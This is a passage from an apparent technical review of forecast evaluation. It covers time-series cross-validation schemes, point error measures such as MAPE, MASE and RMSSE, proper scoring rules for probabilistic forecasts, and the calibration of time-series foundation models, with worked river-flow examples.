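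Lusompa says that Bergmeir and colleagues assume the middle term is close to zero, so the disagreement is about how good that approximation is. The bias disappears as the series grows, but Lusompa doesn't estimate its size in short series. In the simulations with 200 values, it was evidently too small to cancel the advantage of k-fold over a single holdout, though that could be different for a series of 60 values.

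### Blocked cross-validation

Blocked cross-validation keeps neighbouring observations together. The analyst might split the 120 months into five blocks of 24, then test on months 49 to 72 and train on the other four blocks. Most test months then have no close neighbour in the training data, whereas with random folds nearly all of them do.

A variant called hv-blocked cross-validation also removes the months next to the test block from the training data. For a model with five lags, that could mean dropping months 44 to 48 and 73 to 77, which leaves 86 of the 96 training months. Removing five months on either side of 24 randomly chosen test months would leave only about ten. Blocking therefore makes it possible to separate the training data from the test data while keeping most of the training months. However, hv-blocked cross-validation still trains on months after the test block, so it can't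 show how well a method forecasts when the series later changes in a way that isn't in the training data.

Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2020), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, compared blocked and random cross-validation with time-ordered tests. They objected that earlier simulations had used several test sets for cross-validation but only one for the holdout, and had relied on stationary, mostly artificial series. They collected 174 real series from fields such as finance, energy and meteorology, each with at least 500 values. A statistical test classified 97 as stationary and 77 as non-stationary.

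In one study, researchers compared eleven methods of estimating a model's forecast error, using a random forest, a linear regression and a rule-based regression. They applied each method to the first 70 per cent of each series, then refitted the model on that 70 per cent and measured its actual one-step error on the rest. They ranked the methods by how close their estimates came to the actual error.

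On the stationary series, blocked cross-validation had the best average rank, and random k-fold was among the worst. On the non-stationary series, repeated holdout ranked best, followed by blocked cross-validation, with random k-fold last. Repeated holdout picks ten origins at random, trains on the stretch before each one and tests on the stretch after it. It beat the single holdout on both groups, consistent with Tashman's advice. Random k-fold tended to underestimate the error, while most of the other methods overestimated it.

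These rankings average very mixed results, and no method was best everywhere. The result for random k-fold on stationary series is also fragile. In a 2019 preprint with only 62 series, Cerqueira and colleagues found that random k-fold was the best method on the 31 stationary ones. In both versions, ordered tests did better on non-stationary series.

Hewamalage and colleagues criticise the choice of models in the 2020 study. None of the three models had a specific way to handle trends or other changes, and validating an unsuitable model has limited value. An analyst could instead remove a predictable trend or seasonal pattern, or model the changes from one step to the next, and then use k-fold on the resulting stationary series.

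This works for some kinds of non-stationarity but not for a gradual change in how each value depends on the previous ones. In *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes*, Schnaubelt (2019) simulated autoregressive series whose coefficients drifted slowly, which removing a trend doesn't correct. Cross-validation had the smallest errors when the coefficients were constant, but its errors grew fastest as the drift became stronger, and time-ordered tests became more accurate. When Schnaubelt applied a trading model to the daily prices of all S&P 500 companies from 1990 to 2015, random cross-validation gave the worst estimates of the model's error and time-ordered tests gave the best. The difference was about 10 per cent of the estimated error.

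The bias can be small. Khan and colleagues used weather forecasts to predict the output of a solar plant in Porto one day ahead. They found that shuffled cross-validation underestimated the error only slightly. Over a full test year, their best models had an RMSE of 11.6 per cent of the plant's capacity.

A rolling origin is the safest choice when the series is long enough, and Hewamalage and colleagues recommend it too. They reserve k-fold cross-validation for short series, after checking for non-stationarity and autocorrelated residuals. Even for short series, blocked folds seem better than random ones, given the results on real series.

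### Models trained on many series

Many recent models learn from hundreds of series at once, such as the flow records of all the gauges in a country. If the model will also forecast for gauges that are not yet built, a split by time alone doesn't test its accuracy on new series. The forecaster can also hold out whole series, training on the early years of some rivers and testing on the later years of others. *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?* (2026) uses this design and, for its artificial datasets, divides both the time steps and the series into 70 per cent training, 10 per cent validation and 20 per cent test data.

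Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026), in *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, compared splitting by time alone with splitting by both series and time, using 11 datasets and 10 types of neural network. They held out 30 per cent of the series for the final test. Splitting by both led them to choose models that forecast better, but splitting by time alone gave slightly closer estimates of the final error. A forecaster with enough series could therefore split by both to choose a model and by time alone to estimate its accuracy.

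### Whether to hold data out at all

All these designs reserve some data for testing, which leaves less for training. Bergmeir and Benítez note in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation* that the traditional holdout never uses the end of the series for training or the beginning for testing. Some econometricians argue that models should be compared on the full sample instead.

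In the early 2000s, Atsushi Inoue and Lutz Kilian argued in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* that a test on the whole sample is more likely to detect a real predictive relationship than a test on held-out data. They also rejected the idea that held-out data protect against false discoveries, because a researcher can try many models on the holdout too and report only the best. Francis Diebold, who co-developed the standard test for comparing two sets of forecasts, argued in 2015 that researchers misuse it when they hold out data to compare models. In his view, simpler and more convincing full-sample methods exist for that purpose.

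A shorter test period makes the comparison between models less precise. If the monthly differences in squared error between two models are independent, comparing them over 60 months instead of 120 makes the standard error of the average difference √2, or about 1.4, times as large, so a small but real advantage could easily go unnoticed.

Full-sample comparisons have to correct for the fact that a model fits its own training data too well. The Akaike information criterion does this by adding a penalty for each parameter. With n observations, k parameters and normally distributed errors, it is, up to a constant,

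AIC = n ln(in-sample MSE) + 2k

One method corrects each model's in-sample error for its number of parameters, k, and chooses the model with the lowest corrected value. This is practical for a few small linear models, but a random forest has no obvious k, and neither does a forecast from an outside agency. Hansen shows that the correction also fails for linear models at longer horizons, where the amount by which in-sample error understates multi-step error is no longer proportional to k because it also depends on the correlation between overlapping errors.

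A full-sample criterion gives a model a single score for the whole period, whereas a rolling-origin test can show how its accuracy changed over time. For example, the test can show that a model did well for eight years and then failed after a dam opened. Diebold accepts that held-out tests are informative about how models performed during particular historical episodes.

The forecaster refits the chosen method on the full record before using it, so holding data out for testing takes no data away from the final forecasts. It does make the comparison between methods less precise, which may lead to the wrong choice. For two small regressions on a short, stable series, that risk is a good reason to compare them on the full sample instead. Someone who needs to know the likely error twelve months ahead, or who wants to compare a neural network with climatology, still needs a test on held-out data.

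## Measuring the error of single-number forecasts

The choice of error measure can decide which forecasting method looks best. Suppose a river's mean monthly flow over four months was 10, 12, 8 and 30 m³/s. Forecast A was exact in the first three months but far too low in the fourth, when the river flooded, while Forecast B was wrong by 4 m³/s every month.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | MAE | RMSE | MAPE |
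|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 10 | 12 | 8 | 30 | | | |
| Forecast A | 10 | 12 | 8 | 18 | 3 | 6 | 10% |
| Forecast B | 14 | 16 | 12 | 26 | 4 | 4 | 34% |

MAPE, the mean absolute percentage error, expresses each error as a percentage of the outcome before averaging. A has the lower MAE and MAPE, but B has the lower RMSE. A's one error of 12 adds 144 to the sum of squares, more than twice as much as B's four errors (64). A's advantage is larger on MAPE because 12 is only 40 per cent of the flood flow, whereas B's error of 4 is half of the lowest flow. A flood manager would prefer B, and someone whose costs rise in proportion to each month's error would prefer A.

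### Why the measure favours the mean or the median

A forecaster can at best describe a distribution of possible flows. A single-number forecast summarizes that distribution, and the best summary depends on the error measure.

For squared error it is the mean. If the distribution has mean μ and the forecast is c, then

expected squared error = variance + (μ − c)²

which is smallest when c = μ. For absolute error it is the median. Raising the forecast slightly increases the error whenever the outcome falls below it and reduces the error by the same amount whenever the outcome falls above it. Raising the forecast therefore helps until both cases are equally likely.

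The mean and the median are the same for a symmetric distribution but can be far apart for a skewed one. Take a stream that is dry in a given month with probability 0.6 and flows at 10 m³/s with probability 0.4:

| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median) | 4 | 40 |
| 4 (the mean) | 4.8 | 24 |

The forecast of 4 m³/s has the lowest expected squared error, even though the flow is never 4 m³/s. The forecast of 0 has the lowest expected absolute error but is useless for planning water storage.

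The same problem affects every intermittent series, which is one with many zeros, such as daily rainfall in a dry region or sales of a spare part. Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2013), in *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting*, simulated a part that customers ordered in a fifth of all periods, almost always one at a time. Always forecasting zero had the lowest MAE, at 0.20, so a shop that chose its method by MAE would never stock the part. Exponential smoothing and Croston's method, which smooths order sizes and the gaps between orders separately, both had an MAE of 0.32. The zero forecast had the highest MSE, at 0.202, compared with 0.169 for exponential smoothing and 0.163 for Croston's method.

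An expert can score worse than someone who ignores the data if the error measure doesn't suit the type of forecast. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. A "statistician" who knew exactly how the values were generated forecast the true mean each day, while a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lower MSE, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist had a slightly lower MAE, 0.96 against 0.97, and a percentage error about 18 times smaller. When Gneiting used the statistician's knowledge to forecast the median instead, the MAE fell to 0.86.

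### Percentage errors

With e for the error, y for the outcome and n for the number of forecasts,

MAPE = (100/n) Σ |e| / |y|

MAPE has no units, so people who know nothing about a series can understand it and can use it to compare forecasts for large and small rivers. Gneiting cites three business surveys from 1995 to 2007 in which between 44 and 52 per cent of respondents used percentage errors.

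A percentage error only makes sense if zero on the scale means none of the quantity. If the forecast is 2 °C and the outcome is 1 °C, the error is 100 per cent in Celsius but about 5 per cent in Fahrenheit.

Outcomes near zero can distort MAPE even for quantities with a true zero. If the forecast flow for a month is 0.5 m³/s and the actual flow is 0.1, the error is 400 per cent, which can outweigh years of good forecasts in the average. If the outcome is exactly zero, MAPE is undefined. Hewamalage and colleagues note that some software then leaves out the zeros, so wrongly forecasting flow for a dry month does not affect the score. On seasonal series, MAPE also gives little weight to errors at the peaks, because it divides them by large outcomes.

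MAPE also favours forecasts that are too low. If flow can't be negative, a forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100 per cent, but one that is too high has no such limit. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, repeat an example by Kolassa and Schütz in which the outcome is equally likely to lie anywhere from 10 to 50. The mean and median are both 30, yet a forecast of 22 has a lower expected MAPE than a forecast of 30 (38 per cent against 44), even though its expected absolute error is higher (11.6 against 10). Dividing by y gives low outcomes more weight, so the forecast with the lowest expected MAPE is the median after weighting each outcome by 1/y. Here that is √(10 × 50), or about 22.4.

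Symmetric MAPE, or sMAPE, divides by the forecast as well as the outcome:

sMAPE = (1/n) Σ 200 |e| / (|y| + |ŷ|)

Symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) is called symmetric because it stays the same if the forecast and the outcome are swapped. However, it tends to favour forecasts that are slightly too high. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 80 scores 22.2 and a forecast of 120 scores 18.2. It also fails on intermittent series, because when the outcome is zero, every forecast other than zero scores the maximum of 200, whether it was 0.01 or 50. The forecast that minimises expected sMAPE has no name, and the review *Forecasting* (2020) notes that it has to be found numerically. It is therefore hard to tell a forecaster what to aim for.

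The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) is a better percentage for most purposes. It divides the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the outcomes, which gives 20 per cent for A and 27 per cent for B in the opening example. WAPE can still be calculated when one month is dry, but not when the whole test period has no flow. Like MAE, it can favour a forecast of zero on intermittent series. On a series with a strong trend, the sum of the outcomes may also be a poor guide to the size of any one outcome.

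### Scaled errors

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed dividing by how much the series usually changes instead of by its level. The mean absolute scaled error, MASE, is the MAE of the forecasts divided by the in-sample MAE of a naive forecast:

MASE = MAE / [ (1/(T−m)) Σ |y(t) − y(t−m)| ]

The sum runs over the training data, from t = m+1 to T. With m = 1 the scale is the average change from one month to the next, and with m = 12 it is the average change from the same month a year earlier. If the river's flow in the opening example changed by 6 m³/s on average from month to month, the MASE would be 0.5 for A and 0.67 for B. Two published MASE figures for the same forecasts can differ because one uses m = 1 and the other m = 12.

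The squared counterpart is the root mean squared scaled error:

RMSSE = √( MSE / [ (1/(T−m)) Σ (y(t) − y(t−m))² ] )

On a single series with fixed training data, MASE ranks methods in the same order as MAE, and RMSSE in the same order as RMSE, because scaling divides every method's error by the same number. MASE therefore favours forecasts of the median, and RMSSE favours forecasts of the mean.

This is why RMSSE suits intermittent series better. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes a contest to forecast 42,840 series of Walmart sales. Earlier contests in the sequence had no intermittent series, but this one had many, and the organisers measured accuracy with a version of RMSSE, which is aimed at the mean.

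Scaled errors work well on series with zeros or trends. Hyndman and Koehler compared measures on three real series, including monthly returns on Disney shares and sales of a lubricant. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) was the only one they could use on all three, since the others produced infinite or undefined values. The scale is based on the changes between neighbouring values, so it remains meaningful on a rising series, where those changes can stay about the same size while the level doubles.

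MASE is easy to misread at longer horizons. Its denominator (with m = 1) is the naive forecast's mean absolute error only one step ahead, so a value above 1 doesn't necessarily mean that a method is worse than the naive forecast at the horizon being tested. On a random walk with normally distributed steps, the naive forecast's own MASE is about 1 at one month ahead and about √12, or 3.5, at twelve. A method with a MASE of 2 at twelve months would therefore be far better than the naive forecast. For the same reason, MASE values from tests with different horizons are not comparable.

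The scale can also be out of date. If a river's flow was steady during training but becomes erratic after a new dam opens, the denominator is too small for the test period. Hewamalage and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose MASE was above 1 even though the benchmark had a larger error on the test data. If the flow hardly changed during training, the denominator is close to zero, and if it never changed, both measures are undefined.

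### Errors relative to a benchmark

An alternative is the ratio used in the skill score, such as the relative MAE, which is the method's MAE divided by the benchmark's MAE on the same test data. Both errors are measured over the same months and horizons, so a long horizon or a change in the river affects both.

An older approach divides each error by the naive benchmark's error for the same month and then averages the ratios. This is much less reliable because the naive forecast is sometimes almost exactly right by luck, which makes that month's ratio enormous. In an intermittent series, zero often follows zero, so the naive forecast has no error and the ratio is undefined.

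Even the ratio of averages depends on how well the benchmark performs. If the last month before the origin was a flood, the naive forecast repeats the flood flow for every later month, and almost any method looks good beside it. Using many origins reduces this problem. Reporting the benchmark's error alongside the ratio also helps readers see whether a low ratio comes from a good method or a bad benchmark.

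### Choosing the measure before forecasting

Since the best single number depends on the error measure, Gneiting argues that it is not meaningful to ask for "a forecast" and choose the measure later. The person asking should either name the measure in advance or ask for a particular summary, such as the mean, and score it with a measure that suits that summary. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, Kolassa (2020) takes this further in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, arguing that anyone who wants to use several measures should ask for a separate forecast for each.

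The error measure should depend on how the forecast will be used. Someone filling a reservoir needs the total inflow over the year, which can be forecast by adding monthly means but generally not by adding monthly medians. If each of twelve months has the distribution of the stream above, the expected annual total is 12 × 4 = 48 (in monthly units of m³/s), but the twelve medians add up to zero. The reservoir manager should therefore ask for means and score them by squared error. If the harm from a wrong forecast is proportional to the size of the error in either direction, the median and MAE are appropriate. If running short does more harm than having too much, neither the mean nor the median is right, and the forecaster needs another point of the distribution.

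The choice of error measure also affects training, because a model fitted by minimising squared error learns to predict the mean. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that train the new method on absolute error and all its competitors on squared error, then compare them by MAE. Part of the new method's advantage may then come from being trained on the measure used to score it, rather than from being a better model.

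Some evidence suggests that the choice of measure often matters less than this theory implies. In a large empirical study, *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2021), Koutsandreas and colleagues found that the average rankings of forecasting methods differed only slightly between commonly used measures. Hewamalage and colleagues report that the study also found that training on one measure and testing on another made little difference to accuracy. They also cite an earlier study by Bermúdez and colleagues, in which exponential smoothing worked better when fitted to a mix of MAPE, RMSE and MAE, even when the final test used only one of them.

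Error measures may plausibly agree on which forecasts are better when the errors are roughly symmetric or one method is clearly better, but a large sample alone doesn't guarantee agreement. Davydenko and Fildes studied 4,779 statistical forecasts that managers at a European maker of household and personal-care goods had adjusted by hand, covering 412 products. MAPE rose from 47.9 to 56.9 per cent after the adjustments, which suggests that they made the forecasts worse. However, the median percentage error fell from 25.0 to 20.0, and MASE fell from 0.96 to 0.90, which suggest that the adjustments helped. The worst upward adjustments tended to come in months when sales turned out to be low, and MAPE gives extra weight to errors in those months.

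It therefore makes sense to choose a method by one measure, fixed in advance, and to report a few others as a check. The choice of measure was not critical if they agree. When they disagree, the forecaster should look for the cause rather than switch to the measure that favours a preferred method. The cause is often skewness, a few very large errors, or outcomes near zero.

### Averaging over horizons

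A single average over all horizons mostly reflects the long ones, because errors usually grow with the horizon. If the MSE is proportional to the horizon, as it is for the naive forecast on a random walk, the last six months of a twelve-month path account for 73 per cent of the total squared error and the first three for 8 per cent. Halving every error in the first three months would reduce the overall RMSE by 3 per cent.

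A water manager who revises the plan every month might value that improvement more than any improvement at month twelve. The clearest solution is to report the error separately for each horizon, or at least for the horizons that affect decisions. If a single figure is needed, the forecaster can weight the horizons by their importance to the user, again setting the weights before seeing the results.

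### Averaging over many series

Averaging MAE or RMSE across rivers gives most of the weight to the largest ones. A 5 per cent error on a river of 1,000 m³/s counts as much as a 100 per cent error on a river of 50 m³/s. This weighting is reasonable when the user cares about total water volume, but not when each river supplies a different town.

Scaled and relative errors can be compared across rivers, but the result still depends on the type of average. The table gives the relative MAE of three hypothetical methods on five rivers.

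| | Method P | Method Q | Method R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers 1, 2 and 3 (each) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.20 |
| River 4 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| River 5 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 1.20 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.32 | **0.95** | 0.97 |
| Geometric mean | 1.15 | 0.95 | **0.64** |
| Average rank | **1.6** | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Each method is best on one of the averages. P has the best average rank because it narrowly beats Q on four rivers, and ranks don't reflect how badly it does on the fifth. R has by far the best geometric mean because it is almost perfect on one river, although it is 20 per cent worse than the benchmark on the other four. Q narrowly has the best arithmetic mean, which doesn't show how different Q and R are.

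The arithmetic mean is sensitive to very large ratios, which can arise when the denominator is small. It also treats halving and doubling an error unequally. Davydenko and Fildes point out that the usual MASE over many series has this flaw because it is an arithmetic mean of ratios. They recommend the geometric mean of relative MAEs, weighted by the number of forecasts for each series. In their experiments, this geometric mean was slightly biased when a series had very few forecasts, but the bias was negligible with more than four forecasts per series.

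The geometric mean has the opposite weakness, as method R shows. A ratio of zero on one river makes the whole average zero, however bad the other results are. In their comparison of recent models, Shchur and colleagues limit this effect by treating any ratio below 0.01 as 0.01 and any above 100 as 100. This prevents absurd results but would not have changed R's score here.

Ranking the methods on each series by RMSE or MAE avoids any problem with scale, and Hewamalage and colleagues consider it a robust way to compare methods across series. Hyndman and Koehler left ranks out of their comparison because ranks don't measure the size of the errors and depend on how many methods are included. The win rate, which is the share of pairwise comparisons that a method wins, has the same two drawbacks. Shchur and colleagues report it with their skill score so that readers can see how often a model wins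 and by how much.

The simplest remedy with five rivers is to print all five results. If there are thousands, a plot of the ratios shows whether a good average comes from small gains on nearly all of them or large gains on a few. If all the rivers flow into one reservoir and its manager needs only the total inflow, the forecaster should add up the forecasts and measure the error of the sum, because errors on different rivers may partly cancel.

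## Scoring forecasts that give probabilities

A reservoir manager who wants to keep the risk of running dry below 5 per cent needs a probability forecast. Probability forecasts are harder to score than single-number forecasts because the forecast is a distribution and the outcome is one value. If a forecaster gives drought a 10 per cent chance and a drought follows, the forecast may still have been right, and judging whether it was takes many forecasts and outcomes.

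### Calibration and sharpness

Forecasts are calibrated if their probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, drought should occur in about a tenth of the months with a forecast drought risk of 10 per cent. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, argue that forecasters should make their distributions as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

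The simplest check of calibration is interval coverage: a 90 per cent interval should contain the outcome about 90 per cent of the time. This check is weak in small samples. Over 60 independent months, a calibrated 90 per cent interval misses six outcomes on average, but two to ten misses would be unremarkable.

The probability integral transform, or PIT, checks the whole distribution. It is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome:

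PIT = F(y)

Here F(z) is the forecast probability of a flow no higher than z. If the forecast gave a 30 per cent chance of a flow at or below the one that occurred, the PIT is 0.3. Calibrated forecasts produce PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. A U-shaped histogram means too many outcomes fell in the tails of the forecast distributions, so the distributions were too narrow. A hump in the middle means the distributions were too wide, and a concentration of values near 1 means the forecasts were too low.

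A flat histogram doesn't prove that the forecasts are good. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes from normal distributions with variance 1 and a mean that changed each time. One forecaster knew the mean and gave the exact distribution. A "climatological" forecaster always gave the long-run distribution, with intervals 1.4 times as wide. A third gave an equal mixture of the true distribution and a copy of it shifted up or down by 1 at random. A fourth gave a distribution that was randomly too high, too low or too wide. The last two forecasters' mistakes cancelled out over time, so all four histograms were essentially flat.

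### Why a scoring rule must be proper

A scoring rule combines calibration and sharpness into one number, S(F, y), for each forecast F and outcome y. With lower scores better, the rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution G:

E S(G, Y) ≤ E S(F, Y) for every F, when Y comes from G

A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters can get the best expected score only by stating exactly what they believe. Some writers define scores as rewards instead of penalties, which reverses the signs.

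Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of drought is 30 per cent and states a probability p. Let o be 1 if drought comes and 0 if not. Scoring by the absolute difference |p − o| seems reasonable, but the expected score is

0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p = 0.3 + 0.4p

This is lowest at p = 0, so the forecaster does best by forecasting no chance of drought. Squaring the difference gives the Brier score, (p − o)², whose expected value is 0.21 + (p − 0.3)². That is lowest at p = 0.3, the probability the forecaster actually believes.

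Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show how far an improper scoring rule can mislead. They used 16,015 two-day forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each made up of five runs of a weather model. The forecasts were overconfident, with typical errors 1.55 times as large as the spread of the five runs. They turned each set of runs into a normal distribution, multiplied its standard deviation by a factor r, and looked for the r with the best average score. Under four proper scores, the best values of r were between 1.62 and 2.41, which widened the forecasts as expected.

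Two improper scores were best at 0.05 and 0.02, values that left almost no uncertainty in the forecast. One score was the forecast density at the outcome, and the other was the forecast probability of a value within one millibar of the outcome. A forecaster can raise the expected score under either by putting all the probability on the most likely value.

### Quantiles and intervals

If the forecast is a single quantile q at level τ, the matching proper score is the pinball loss:

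- τ(y − q) if the outcome is at or above q
- (1 − τ)(q − y) if the outcome is below q

If the forecast 90 per cent quantile is 20 m³/s, the pinball loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9 when the flow is 30 m³/s, but only 0.1 × 10 = 1 when it is 10 m³/s. If the forecast is already the true quantile, raising it slightly adds to the loss nine times out of ten, but each addition is a ninth of the saving in the remaining case, so the two balance. Pinball loss is the natural choice when errors in one direction are worse. If each unit of forecasting too low is nine times as bad as each unit of forecasting too high, the 90 per cent quantile minimises the expected loss.

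For a central interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the interval score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the interval)

The score is the interval's width plus 2/α times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval, and lower scores are better. The distance is zero if the outcome lies inside. A 90 per cent interval has α = 0.1, so each unit of distance adds 20 to the score. If the flow is 23, the interval from 10 to 20 scores 10 + 20 × 3 = 70, while the interval from 5 to 25 scores 20. If the flow is 15, the narrow interval scores 10 and the wide one 20. Raising the upper end by one unit always adds 1 for width and reduces the penalty by up to 20 when the outcome lies above that end, so it lowers the expected score only while the chance of such an outcome exceeds 5 per cent.

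Reporting coverage and average width separately can favour a bad method. Gneiting and Raftery compared three kinds of 95 per cent interval on 100,000 forecasts of a simulated series whose variability kept changing. All three had coverage within 0.1 percentage points of 95 per cent. The narrowest kind had an average width of 3.79, but it shrank to a single point when the series was most uncertain. Its interval score was 10.64, worse than the 9.55 for intervals based on the true distribution, which had an average width of 4.00.

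### Whole distributions

The continuous ranked probability score, CRPS, extends the Brier score to a whole distribution. For every threshold z, it compares the forecast probability of a flow no higher than z with what happened, and adds up the squared differences:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The term 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the flow was no higher than z and 0 otherwise. An equivalent formula is easier to use with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that together represent the distribution. With X and X′ for two independent draws from the forecast,

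CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Suppose an ensemble has two members, 10 and 14, and the outcome is 11. The members miss by 1 and 3, an average of 2. Two random draws from the ensemble, with replacement, are equally likely to differ by 0 or 4, also an average of 2. The CRPS is the average miss minus half the average difference between draws, or 2 − 1 = 1.

CRPS has the units of the data and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number, so it can be used to compare probability forecasts with point forecasts. It also equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels. *Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) uses this relation to approximate CRPS from nine quantiles in a continuing test on software-development activity. In its results up to February 2026, the seasonal naive forecast had the fifth-best average rank of eleven methods on MASE but the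 worst on CRPS. A method can therefore give good point forecasts while representing their uncertainty poorly.

The logarithmic score looks only at the forecast density f at the outcome:

LogS(F, y) = −ln f(y)

It penalizes outcomes that were nearly impossible under the forecast much more heavily than CRPS does. The table compares two normal forecast distributions centred on 20 m³/s.

| | Standard deviation 2 | Standard deviation 5 |
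|---|---|---|
| CRPS if the flow is 20 | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| CRPS if the flow is 30 | 8.87 | 7.26 |
| Logarithmic score if the flow is 20 | 1.61 | 2.53 |
| Logarithmic score if the flow is 30 | 14.11 | 4.53 |

The narrow forecast scores better when the flow is 20 and worse when it is 30. Under CRPS, its gain over three months at 20 offsets its loss in one month at 30, but under the logarithmic score, offsetting that loss takes eleven months at 20.

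That harshness is useful when the main danger is a forecast that rules out something possible, and when the method supplies a full density. It was a drawback in the air-pressure study, where the five model runs sometimes agreed almost perfectly by chance. Partly because of those few cases, choosing the widening factor by logarithmic score gave the largest value, 2.41. Gneiting and Raftery suggest CRPS as a less sensitive alternative. It is also easier to apply to ensembles, which have no density, and to flow forecasts for streams that are often completely dry.

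### Ordered categories

Seasonal forecasts often give probabilities for categories such as dry, normal and wet. The ranked probability score compares cumulative probabilities, so it takes account of how far the forecast was from the right category. With Y, O and P for the cumulative forecast, outcome and climatology, the ranked probability skill score is

RPSS = 1 − Σ(Y(k) − O(k))² / Σ(P(k) − O(k))²

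Suppose dry, normal and wet seasons are equally likely in the long run, and the season turns out dry. A forecast of 50 per cent dry and 50 per cent normal has a ranked probability skill score (RPSS) of 0.55. A forecast of 50 per cent dry and 50 per cent wet scores 0.10, because it put half of its probability two categories away from the outcome. The Brier score, summed over the categories, is the same for both forecasts, so it is the better choice when the categories have no order. ECMWF's *Evaluation System*, which sets out the scoring for a contest in sub-seasonal weather forecasting, uses the RPSS for temperature and rainfall and the Brier skill score for the phases of a tropical weather cycle.

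Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when they are based on a proper score. In the three-category example, climatology scores 0.56 in a dry or wet season but 0.22 in a normal one, so dividing by its score season by season gives normal seasons two and a half times the weight of the others. A forecaster with no information beyond climatology could exaggerate the chance of a normal season, stating 22 per cent for dry, 56 for normal and 22 for wet, and get an average RPSS of 0.07 instead of the zero that forecasting climatology would give. Adding up the scores over all seasons before dividing fixes this, and gives the exaggerated forecast an expected skill of about −0.06. ECMWF calculates its scores for each 13-week period this way.

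### Judging forecasters only by disasters

People tend to examine forecasts after something terrible has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) mentions the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, which killed 309 people. An Italian court later convicted six scientists of manslaughter, and the supreme court acquitted them in 2015.

Evaluating forecasts only on extreme outcomes rewards forecasters who always predict extremes. Lerch and colleagues showed this with 10,000 simulated outcomes and three forecasters. The "perfect" forecaster used all the available information correctly, the "unconditional" one always gave the long-run distribution, and the "extremist" shifted the perfect forecast upwards by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes.

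| | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | **0.46** | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | **0.79** |

The extremist scores by far the worst overall but the best on extreme outcomes. In this simulation only a third of the variance was predictable, so when the outcome was 2.4, the centre of the perfect forecast had been 0.8 on average, and the rest was unpredictable. The problem becomes small when outcomes are highly predictable, because the best forecasts then come close even to extreme values.

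Multiplying a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome makes it improper. A forecaster who believes the density is g gets the best expected score by stating a density proportional to w(y)g(y). If only months with floods count, the best strategy is to forecast a flood with probability 1 every month, however unlikely one is, because false alarms are not scored. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that grouping forecasts by outcome also biases the evaluation, even if the forecasts are calibrated.

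Grouping by forecast instead of outcome avoids the bias. An evaluator can take every month with a stated flood risk above 50 per cent and count how many had floods, which includes the false alarms. To compare forecasters with an emphasis on floods, Lerch and colleagues recommend scores such as the threshold-weighted CRPS:

∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The weight now depends on the threshold z, not on the outcome. With w(z) = 1 above flood level and 0 below, the score includes every month but evaluates only the probabilities of flood-level flows. In the simulation, this score restored the right order, with 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the unconditional one and 0.575 for the extremist. The small gap between the first two shows that even 10,000 outcomes contain little information about rare events. Lerch and colleagues know of no obvious equivalent for single-number forecasts,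 which is a good reason to ask for probabilities when extremes matter.

### Are time-series foundation models well calibrated?

A time-series foundation model is a large model pretrained on many series, so that users can apply it to a new series without fitting it to that series. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested the calibration of five such models: Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong. They compared these models with ARIMA and the neural network N-BEATS, which they fitted to each dataset.

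Adler and colleagues measured calibration separately from sharpness, because scores such as CRPS combine the two. On glucose readings, ARIMA ranked first on a score based on pinball loss, although its calibration was the worst of the seven models. Their main measure, the probabilistic calibration error, is the average gap between each quantile's level, from 10 to 90 per cent, and the share of outcomes at or below that quantile. They loosely regard values below 0.05 as good. The table gives the results for forecasts up to 64 steps ahead.

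| | Foundation models (range) | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews, hourly | 0.012–0.015 | 0.061 | 0.176 |
| Walmart sales, daily | 0.031–0.052 | 0.108 | 0.131 |
| Glucose, every 5 minutes | 0.031–0.050 | 0.092 | 0.141 |
| Heart rate, every second | 0.048–0.077 | 0.121 | 0.204 |
| New York crime, daily | 0.014–0.035 | 0.103 | 0.168 |
| US patents, monthly | 0.154–0.259 | 0.242 | 0.247 |

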